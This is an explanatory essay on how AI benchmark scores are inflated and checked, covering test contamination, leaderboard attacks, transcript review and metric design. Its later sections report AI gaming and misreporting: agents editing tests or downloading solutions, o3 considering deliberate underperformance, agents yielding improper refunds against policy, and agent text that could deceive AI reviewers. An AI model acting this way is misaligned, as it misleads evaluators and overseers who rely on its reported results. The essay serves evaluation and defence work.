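*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new version of the ImageNet test, which measures how well programs recognise objects in photographs. ImageNet's creators had collected photographs from the website Flickr and asked online workers which ones showed a given object. Recht and colleagues repeated the process with other photographs from about the same period and recorded each photograph's "selection frequency", the share of workers who said it showed the object. They then chose 10,000 photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test.

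Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best program went from 82.9% to 72.2%. There were three possible explanations:

- The programs had adapted to the old test, because researchers had spent years choosing whatever scored best on it.
- The new photographs were harder.
- The new sample was unlucky. With 10,000 photographs, this could explain only about one point.

Newer programs lost slightly fewer points than older ones on the new test. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the programs' ranking hardly changed. The first explanation predicts that newer programs should lose more, since researchers had had longer to adapt them to the old test.

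The second explanation had direct support. When Recht and colleagues used only photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. With the most frequently selected photographs, accuracy rose by 2.1 points. All three sets had correct labels, so a seemingly minor choice about which photographs to include changed the result by 14 points.

But the main test was supposed to match the original on selection frequency, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* why it did not. Recht and colleagues had estimated each photograph's selection frequency from about ten workers. If 60% of all workers would select a photograph, there is about a one in six chance that at least eight out of ten will. The Flickr pool contained many such borderline photographs, whereas ImageNet's creators had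 already removed most of theirs. A new photograph with eight votes was therefore more likely than an old one to have received that many by chance.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one. Most of the programs' 11.7-point drop came from bias in how the new test's photographs were matched to the old ones. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points remained unexplained, with a margin of error of 1.5.

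### Results from 2025 and 2026

Rankings have often survived newer tests of this kind too. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions in existing benchmarks. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed in much the same order. Stable rankings can give a customer some confidence in choosing the better of two models, but they don't help someone who needs to know whether a model is right 95% of the time.

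*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports larger drops for recent models on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% but stayed ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The researchers think the models may have overfitted to the original tasks, but the changed tasks may also be harder, and the ImageNet case shows that a drop of this size can come mostly from the test items.

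A model sometimes reveals directly that it has seen a test. The same researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task that involved writing four-part harmony. It gave the range of notes allowed for each voice, which the hidden tests checked but the instructions didn't mention. A model that knows choral music might have guessed some of these ranges. Stronger evidence comes from an earlier audit that the researchers cite, in which the model kept following such a hidden rule after the auditors changed the task to contradict it.

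They also examined four base models on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions. It also copied a misspelling ("examble"). The researchers counted only complete matches, so coincidence is very unlikely. However, a match doesn't show whether anyone put the test into the training data on purpose.

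They then marked every reproduced question as wrong, kept the denominator unchanged, and recalculated the average scores:

| Base model | Original average | Reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last after the adjustment, but this doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four. It could probably have solved some of the reproduced questions without memorising them, and the adjusted score gives it no credit for any of them. Without memorisation, its average could lie almost anywhere between 68.6 and 85.2, a range that includes the other three models' scores. The adjustment shows that ERNIE's lead is unreliable, but only a test on fresh questions could establish its rank.

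### Measuring something closer to the goal

A fresh test of the same kind has the same weaknesses as the original. If a programming benchmark doesn't measure whether code is readable, a perfect copy won't either. An evaluator can therefore add a measure closer to the goal, as METR did when it asked maintainers whether they would accept AI-written code.

Kirgis and colleagues did something similar with existing logs. In 13 of the sound τ-Bench tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something that company policy forbids. The researchers counted how often each agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but a company that chose between the two on benchmark score alone would have missed a costly difference.

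Such a gap doesn't establish gaming by itself. Someone has to look at what the system did to find out how it earned its points.

### Reading the transcripts

AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate tells evaluators what a model solved, but not how. A transcript records the instructions, the model's messages, the commands it ran and their results. Agents produce far too many of these for people to read them all, so CAISI built a system in which AI models read them first. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains how it works:

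1. Staff write a rubric for each benchmark. It lists the known ways to cheat, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and has an "other" category for anything new.
2. The software combines the rubric with the transcript, the recorded score and the intended solution.
3. Three AI models review this material. For each kind of cheating they find, they give a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason, and the numbers of the relevant messages. They can also add a flag if the cheating led directly to a pass.
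4. The software combines the three reviews. CAISI's published results include cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

Averaging the reviewers' confidence scores involves a trade-off, because it can exclude a case that one reviewer was certain about. Scores of 10, 2 and 2 average 4.7, so the case doesn't count, whereas scores of 9, 7 and 2 average 6, so it does. People then checked every successful case before CAISI reported it.

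CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, such as any internet search, because staff could discard false alarms but could not recover cases the reviewers had missed. Staff used disagreements between reviewers to find unclear rules in the rubric. The reviewers often couldn't tell whether a model had passed the task, so staff gave them the score. The reviewers also mistook legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles for cheating, and became much more reliable once they could see the intended solution.

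### False alarms and missed cases

When cheating is rare, most flags can be false even if the reviewer is good. Suppose 30 of 10,000 runs involve cheating. A reviewer that catches 90% of them finds 27. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the honest runs, it adds 199 false alarms, so only 12% of its 226 flags are correct. Treating every flag as cheating would overstate the number of cheating runs more than sevenfold. But people can check the 226 flagged runs far more easily than all 10,000.

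Missed cases are harder to deal with. Dubois and colleagues advise checking some of the runs that the reviewer did not flag. In this example, three cheating runs remain among 9,774, and a random sample of 300 would probably contain none of them. Finding none in 300 runs shows, with about 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 1%, so there could still be nearly 100 missed cases. Sampling is more efficient where cheating is likely, such as among passes that took suspiciously few steps.

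Evaluators also have to choose the reviewing model carefully. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) used three AI reviewers to check whether models' written reasoning matched their answers, and found that the choice of reviewer mattered. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend revalidating the whole set-up whenever the reviewing model changes. They warn that reviewers sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript, overlook details in the middle of long transcripts, or favour outputs from models similar to themselves. Requiring a reviewer to cite the passage it relies on makes invented findings easier to catch.

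### Hidden reasoning and misled reviewers

Transcripts don't always include the model's reasoning. Without it, an evaluator can still see an agent download a solution or edit a test, but may not be able to tell a deliberate shortcut from a misunderstanding. Reasoning can also show what a model considered but didn't do. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test, then answered honestly.

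Visible reasoning does not reliably reveal gaming either, because a model may leave out what led to its answer. Memorisation is especially hard to detect, because a model that remembers a solution can write it down directly, and its transcript may look like that of a very capable programmer.

The reviewing model can also be misled, since much of what it reads comes from the system under review. If an agent describes its shortcut as a way to keep older programs working, the reviewer may accept the excuse. Dubois and colleagues found that reviewers sometimes started doing the task in the transcript instead of judging it. That was an accident, but a system could in principle include text that diverts the reviewer deliberately. Using reviewers from several developers helps only if the same deception doesn't mislead them all. Human checks of flagged cases don't catch successful deceptions, because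 the reviewer doesn't flag them.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps. This is their reply to the objection that AI reviewers don't solve the problem because someone must then evaluate the reviewer. Their argument is a good reason to expect useful results from imperfect reviewers, but not to treat a clean review as proof that no cheating took place.

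### Which check finds what

| Check | Form | Detects | Misses | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recount from the log | Measurement | Wrong marks and sums | Altered logs | Item-level log, clear rule |
| Reconciliation | Measurement | Dropped cases and runs | Runs that nobody recorded | List of all runs started |
| Bunching test | Measurement | Values moved across a limit | Changes far from the limit | Many individual values |
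| Outside data | Measurement | Figures that don't fit other evidence | The cause of the mismatch | An independent source |
| Independent rerun | Measurement | Undeclared settings, large errors | Small gains from choosing the best run | The same model and settings |
| Fresh parallel test | Behavioural | Memorised answers, narrow practice | Unpublished results, faults both tests share | The model, matched new items |
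| Second measure | Behavioural | A gap between score and goal | The cause of the gap | Experts, users or detailed logs |
| Transcript review | Both | Shortcuts and tampering during the test | Memorised answers, well-disguised shortcuts | Full transcripts, intended solutions |

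## What reduces each form, and what does it cost?

Some remedies for one form of gaming make the other easier. Evaluators can prevent most miscounting by publishing everything behind a score, but developers can then prepare for the test. Hiding the test makes preparation harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the count.

### Records, rules and independent evaluators

Manipulating measurements is harder if the evaluator decides what counts, how many attempts to allow and which failures to exclude before anyone has seen a result. The drawback is that an evaluator who can't correct faulty tasks later has to keep publishing scores that are known to be wrong. A reasonable compromise is to set the procedure for corrections in advance too.

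If the evaluator also publishes every question, answer and mark, anyone can recount the score. Stanford's HELM project does this for nearly all of its language-model tests. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues point out that this raises the risk of contamination.

A public register of every submission, including withdrawn ones, would expose selective reporting, but only if the evaluator runs the test. A developer who can download a benchmark can test a hundred variants privately and register only one. Companies also dislike revealing unreleased models, so a strict register may deter some from submitting.

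*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) studies another remedy for sites such as Chatbot Arena, where a provider can gain by entering many variants. Each provider ranks its own models, and no model can receive a higher final score than one its provider ranked above it. If a provider enters 27 equally good variants, its highest final score will be that of the variant it ranked first, so a lucky score further down the list doesn't help. This works only if the provider submits its ranking before it sees the scores.

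But providers may have a reason to submit a false ranking. A company might have a strong closed model that can't win the overall leaderboard and a weaker open model that could win a separate leaderboard for open models. If it truthfully ranks the closed model first and that model scores low by chance, the open model's score falls too, so the company would do better to rank the open model first. The paper therefore also considers a version in which enough votes override the provider's ranking.

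Evaluators who don't depend on the developer have less reason to miscount in its favour. The US standards institute NIST tests face-recognition software from many vendors on the same hidden data and has no product to sell. But independence costs money, and the evaluator still needs access to the systems. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that companies have more incentive to influence what a benchmark measures as the stakes rise. Even an independent evaluator that counts honestly can produce a slanted ranking if a company has persuaded it to include more of the tasks that the company's model does well.

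### The Ladder

In many machine-learning competitions, contestants submit predictions for data whose correct labels the organiser keeps hidden. A public leaderboard shows each submission's score, and every score reveals a little about the labels.

Contestants can exploit this without any skill at prediction. Suppose a contestant submits many sets of random guesses for 1,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. By chance, each set scores slightly above or below 50%. She flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, which brings the average across all sets to about 51.3%. For each label, she then submits the answer that most of the sets give. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, found in a simulation that this raises the leaderboard score to about 80% within 1,000 submissions. Submitting only the best of 1,000 random sets would give about 55%. On new data, either method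 would be right half the time.

The organiser has counted correctly, so this is behavioural gaming, but the organiser can limit it by publishing less. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed the following procedure:

1. The contestant submits predictions.
2. The organiser scores them on the hidden labels without announcing the result.
3. If the score beats the contestant's displayed best by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
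4. Otherwise, the leaderboard keeps showing the old score.

With a margin of one percentage point, a contestant might see this:

| Submission | Actual score | Score needed for a change | Leaderboard shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | Any | 70% |
| 2 | 70.8% | Above 71% | 70% |
| 3 | 68.9% | Above 71% | 70% |
| 4 | 71.4% | Above 71% | 71% |
| 5 | 71.9% | Above 72% | 71% |

The submitter can't tell that her second submission was better than her third. With this margin, her displayed score can rise only about 100 times however often she submits, which is too few changes to reveal much about the labels.

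Blum and Hardt proved that the displayed score is very likely to stay close to the true accuracy of the contestant's best submission so far. With k submissions and n hidden labels, the error is at most a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

Going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises this limit by less than 26%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error from the random-guessing attack grows with the square root of k, the number of submissions, so the same increase would multiply a small error by about 32. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can remove the error entirely, since the worst-case error can't shrink faster than √(log k/n).

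*The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions* tests a version of the Ladder that uses a statistical significance test to set the margin by which a submission must beat the previous best. In an attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, the usual method of the competition website Kaggle gave badly inflated scores, while the Ladder's inflation stayed within what chance would produce. Recomputing the rankings of 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition with the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten. That competition had little overfitting, so the second test shows that the Ladder does little harm but not that the competition needed it.

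Zheng found a way to defeat the self-adjusting version. The attacker changes only two predictions at a time, which keeps the variation between submissions so small that a gain of two labels passes the significance test. The attacker can therefore learn the answers a pair at a time. The version with a fixed margin doesn't have this weakness.

The guarantee also assumes that each contestant has one account. A contestant who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, just as on an ordinary leaderboard. Showing exact ranks instead of scores doesn't help, because a contestant with two accounts can alternately move each ahead of the other by one label until one of them has every answer. Blum and Hardt describe a stricter variant that compares each submission with the scores at every rank and doesn't need the one-account assumption.

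The number of labels the Ladder needs is a more serious limitation. By Zheng's rule of thumb, which ignores constants, guaranteeing a leaderboard's accuracy to within one percentage point takes about a million labels. With 500 tasks, as in SWE-bench Verified, the guarantee is only to within about 13 points. The Ladder may do much better against the attacks people actually try, but most AI benchmarks are too small for its guarantee to be of much use. The Ladder also doesn't stop a developer who already has the answers or fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

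### Making a metric harder to game

A metric closer to the goal leaves less room for gaming, but it usually costs more to collect. When a proxy is necessary, Manheim describes several ways to make it harder to exploit. He recommends starting with "pre-gaming", which means imagining how people could game a proposed metric before anyone uses it. He warns against adding a rule for every loophole, because people then lose the freedom to find better ways of reaching the goal.

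**Secrecy.** People can't aim at a metric they don't know, though they can still pursue the goal if they understand it. Secrecy becomes less effective as people see who gets rewarded and work out why. Writing a new exam each year helps, but pupils who know the usual kinds of question still have an advantage. People may also think a secret metric is unfair, and if they don't understand the goal either, the rewards will seem arbitrary and won't motivate them.

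**Randomisation.** An evaluator can announce two possible sets of weights and pick one at random after the work is done. Truong and colleagues cite an economic model in which this can work better than any fully transparent scheme. A risk-averse developer will work on all the measured abilities, since any it neglects might turn out to carry a large weight. This holds only if the developer knows better than the evaluator which abilities it can improve with little effort. Random weights match the goal less well than carefully chosen ones, and a developer can score worse through bad luck.

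**Diversification**, or using several metrics, reduces the pressure to neglect whatever a single metric leaves out. If a school's rating depends only on reading and arithmetic, science and art don't count, so even a rough measure of them can help. But the metrics need different weaknesses. Testing more subjects doesn't stop a teacher from changing the answers, and it takes up more teaching time. The evaluator must also check each new metric for loopholes.

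**Deciding details afterwards.** An evaluator can wait until the results are in before setting weights or discarding a measure that people have gamed. This keeps the metric simple and discourages gaming, but it also gives the evaluator the discretion needed to manipulate the measurement. Manheim suggests leaving only part of the metric open and having someone not directly involved decide it. Another safeguard is to specify a random draw in advance and carry it out at the end, so that nobody can choose the winner.

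**Human judgement.** Programmers who rate one another's work can penalise hasty code that would score well on a count of finished tasks. But their time is expensive, and they can win good ratings by flattering colleagues. If rewards are limited, they may also give one another unfairly low ratings.

**Lower stakes.** A bonus for reaching a sales target puts less pressure on staff than one that grows with every sale. But people may stop improving once they reach the threshold, and a limit can become a target. Manheim gives the example of a rule limiting airline crews' working hours. Airlines that had to record the hours tried to schedule crews as close to the maximum as possible, and some crews may have worked more than before. Weaker sanctions might also have reduced the benefits of the English hospital targets.

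An evaluator may be unable to lower the stakes of a public benchmark, because customers and investors decide how much the score matters.

### Benchmarks as elections

A benchmark with many tasks has to combine the results into one ranking, and some methods of doing this are easier to manipulate than others. Gordienko and colleagues treat each task as a voter who ranks the models from best to worst. Training a model on a task moves that model to the top of one voter's list. Election researchers call this "shift bribery" because the briber pays voters to move one candidate up.

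They compared four ways of combining the tasks. Average score, median score and mean win rate each give a model a single number. Under pairwise majority, a model ranks at least as high as another if it does at least as well on half of the tasks or more. Besides the BIG-Bench Hard leaderboard described earlier, they analysed results for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. The table shows how much of each benchmark a developer would have to train on to reach first place:

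| Rule | MMLU: tasks needed by the median model | BIG-Bench Hard: tasks needed by the median model | BIG-Bench Hard: models needing five tasks or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 0.98% |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 0.49% |

Mean win rate is clearly the hardest for a typical model to manipulate. But typical models are far from first place, and models near the top are a more realistic threat. The last column better reflects that threat, and pairwise majority does slightly better there than mean win rate, although the margins of error overlap. The calculations also favour the manipulator, because real training may raise a score only partly and make the model worse at other tasks.

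Gordienko and colleagues proved that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is "NP-hard" under mean win rate, meaning that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. This gives a real benchmark little protection. With 24 tasks there are fewer than 17 million possible sets, which a computer can check one by one, and the researchers found exact answers with standard software. A manipulator also doesn't need the set that takes the least effort, and a developer willing to train on every task can skip the search.

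Mean win rate also has a drawback, because a model's rank can depend on which other models are in the comparison. Partly for this reason, HELM's organisers switched one of their leaderboards to average scores in 2025. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) shows this dependence in rankings based on people's votes between pairs of models. Adding ten copies of a carefully chosen model raised one model from 19th place to 4th, though most models gained between one and seven places. An evaluator who adopts a relative ranking to deter training on the test may therefore make the ranking easier to manipulate through the choice of models entered.

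With pairwise majority, adding a third model can't change how two others compare, but the results can form a cycle. If three tasks rank three models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two tasks out of three. Neither of the two real benchmarks had a cycle for first place.

### When the designer moves first

In the election model, the benchmark is fixed. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study a Stackelberg game, in which the designer chooses the evaluation protocol first and the developers then respond. Each developer has a model of unknown underlying quality and can spend resources to raise the model's score without improving that quality. They ask whether the developers' choices settle into an equilibrium, where no developer gains by changing only its own choice, and whether the resulting ranking reflects quality.

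An example shows why they might not settle. Suppose model A deserves 70 points and model B 65, first place is worth £10 million, and each developer can buy whole points of inflation for £1 million each. If neither spends anything, B's developer can take first place by buying six points. A's developer would then buy two points to regain the lead, and the bidding continues until A has 75 points. B's developer would then need to buy 11 points to win, which costs more than first place is worth, so it stops spending. A's developer then no longer needs its five extra points, and once it stops buying them, the contest starts again.

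The designer can end this contest by giving every model the same practice before the test, as in the experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. If further practice adds nothing, neither developer has any reason to spend money on it, and A wins with 70 points to B's 65. However, the evaluator then has to train every model, which requires computing power, suitable material and a level of access that companies may refuse.

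*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) applies the same order of moves to the weights of individual test items. The designer publishes the weights, and a laboratory decides how much effort to put into each item. In the simplest version of this kind of model, the best weight for an item is

w / (1 + r × c × σ²)

where w is the social value of improvement on the item, r is the laboratory's aversion to risk, c reflects how quickly the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the amount of noise in the score. With r and c both equal to 1, an item with a noise variance of 1 should get half the weight of an equally valuable item without noise. The designer should therefore not weight items by importance alone. But the formula is only as good as the designer's estimate of w. If developers can raise an item's score without improving anything users value, its true w is close to zero, and a designer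 who overlooks this will reward gaming.

A single shared benchmark may also affect what kinds of models companies build. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models the conditions under which developers with different strengths keep specialising or converge at the frontier. Convergence would hurt users who need something the benchmark doesn't measure, even if every score were accurate.

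### Private questions, public design

Truong and colleagues propose to resolve the conflict between secrecy and trust by keeping a benchmark's content, such as the questions and answers, private while making its design public. The design includes what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does.

The paper uses the SAT, a university entrance test, as its example. The SAT's operator keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Keeping questions secret is harder in AI evaluation. Pupils forget most of the questions, but an evaluator who tests a company's model online sends the company every question, and the company may keep them. The paper therefore recommends replacing questions regularly and limiting how often anyone can take the test.

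Some evidence suggests that private or new questions matter. The paper cites an informal test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The sample is tiny, but a gap that large is hard to explain by chance. The recent problems may, however, have been harder.

Keeping test questions private also requires readers to trust whoever holds them. Truong and colleagues discuss Scale AI, which runs leaderboards with unpublished questions and also sells training data to AI developers. If its training data resembles its test questions, its customers' models may have an advantage, even if nobody intended it. Outside researchers can't check for this, reproduce the scores or look for errors in the answers.

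The proposal is unclear about whether the scoring rules should be public. The paper's definition of content, which would be kept private, includes the rule for marking answers and the formula for combining them. Elsewhere the paper counts scoring criteria as part of the design and says that the public should know how evaluators derive the scores. Making the rules public is better, because outsiders can't check whether a reported score follows from a secret rule. Keeping the rules private to reduce behavioural gaming would therefore make measurement manipulation harder to detect.

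Truong and colleagues argue for hiding the formula partly because Chatbot Arena's public rating method lets companies optimise for it. But a secret formula wouldn't stop a provider from privately testing 27 variants and picking the best, because that requires only their scores. An evaluator can keep the questions private, publish the counting rules, and let an independent auditor check both against the full log. Readers then have to trust the auditor, but they don't have to rely on the evaluator's word alone.

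### Scoring tools by what developers do

The most direct remedy for behavioural gaming is to measure something closer to the goal. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI tools that review proposed code changes and suggest corrections. It measures whether the programmer who wrote the change acted on each suggestion, whereas earlier benchmarks compared the suggestions with experts' lists of faults.

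The benchmark collects reviews every day from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. An AI model lists the review tool's suggestions and the problems that programmers later fixed, then matches the two. Precision is the share of suggestions that match a fix, and recall is the share of fixes that the tool had suggested. The benchmark covers more than 500,000 reviewed changes and 18 tools. Because the changes are new, developers can't memorise the test.

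The measure has weaknesses even if nobody games it. A programmer may ignore a good suggestion for lack of time. More than half of the changes had no human activity after the review, so the researchers exclude those by default. They also asked experts to judge 150 comments without seeing how the programmers had responded. Across 11 tools, the experts' ratings correlated with precision at 0.69, which suggests that the measure reflects usefulness, but far from perfectly.

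Zhang and colleagues list five ways to manipulate the scores, with defences against each:

| Way to game the benchmark | Main defence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the tool where programmers accept almost anything | At most 50 changes count for each combination of author, project and tool | A vendor can use many small projects |
| Word suggestions so that the AI judge matches them to fixes | Other AI judges and human spot checks | The judges may share a blind spot |
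| Flood reviews with trivial suggestions | Ignored suggestions lower precision | Programmers may accept trivial suggestions |
| Set up projects that ignore a rival's suggestions | The same limit of 50, and monitoring for odd patterns | A tool with few scored changes is easier to harm |
| Improve the tool only while someone is measuring it | Continuous measurement | Little, as long as measurement doesn't stop |

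Most of these are behavioural gaming, because the benchmark correctly records what programmers did. The second produces a false measurement if the judge credits a suggestion unrelated to the fix.

The defence against flooding is weaker than the researchers suggest. Suppose a tool makes ten suggestions, and programmers fix ten problems in all, including five that the tool pointed out. Its precision and recall are both 50%. The vendor then adds ten minor suggestions, such as clearer variable names, and programmers accept nine because each takes only a few seconds. Precision rises to 14/20, or 70%, and recall to 14/19, or 74%, although the tool finds no additional serious faults. The judge is instructed to skip most formatting-only changes, but not every minor improvement.

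The researchers also have a stake in the results. Most work at Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two work at Greptile and Augment, which make tools that it ranks. Greptile came second for precision in the spring of 2026. The paper discloses these ties, and the code and a sample of the data are public, so outsiders can check much of the scoring.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the best way to raise a score is to make suggestions that programmers act on, which is what the benchmark is meant to encourage. They treat the correlation between scores and experts' ratings as a limit on how far the two can diverge. But they measured it before vendors had much reason to optimise for the benchmark, and it could weaken once they do. To find out, an evaluator would have to pay experts to repeat the comparison after vendors have had time to adapt.
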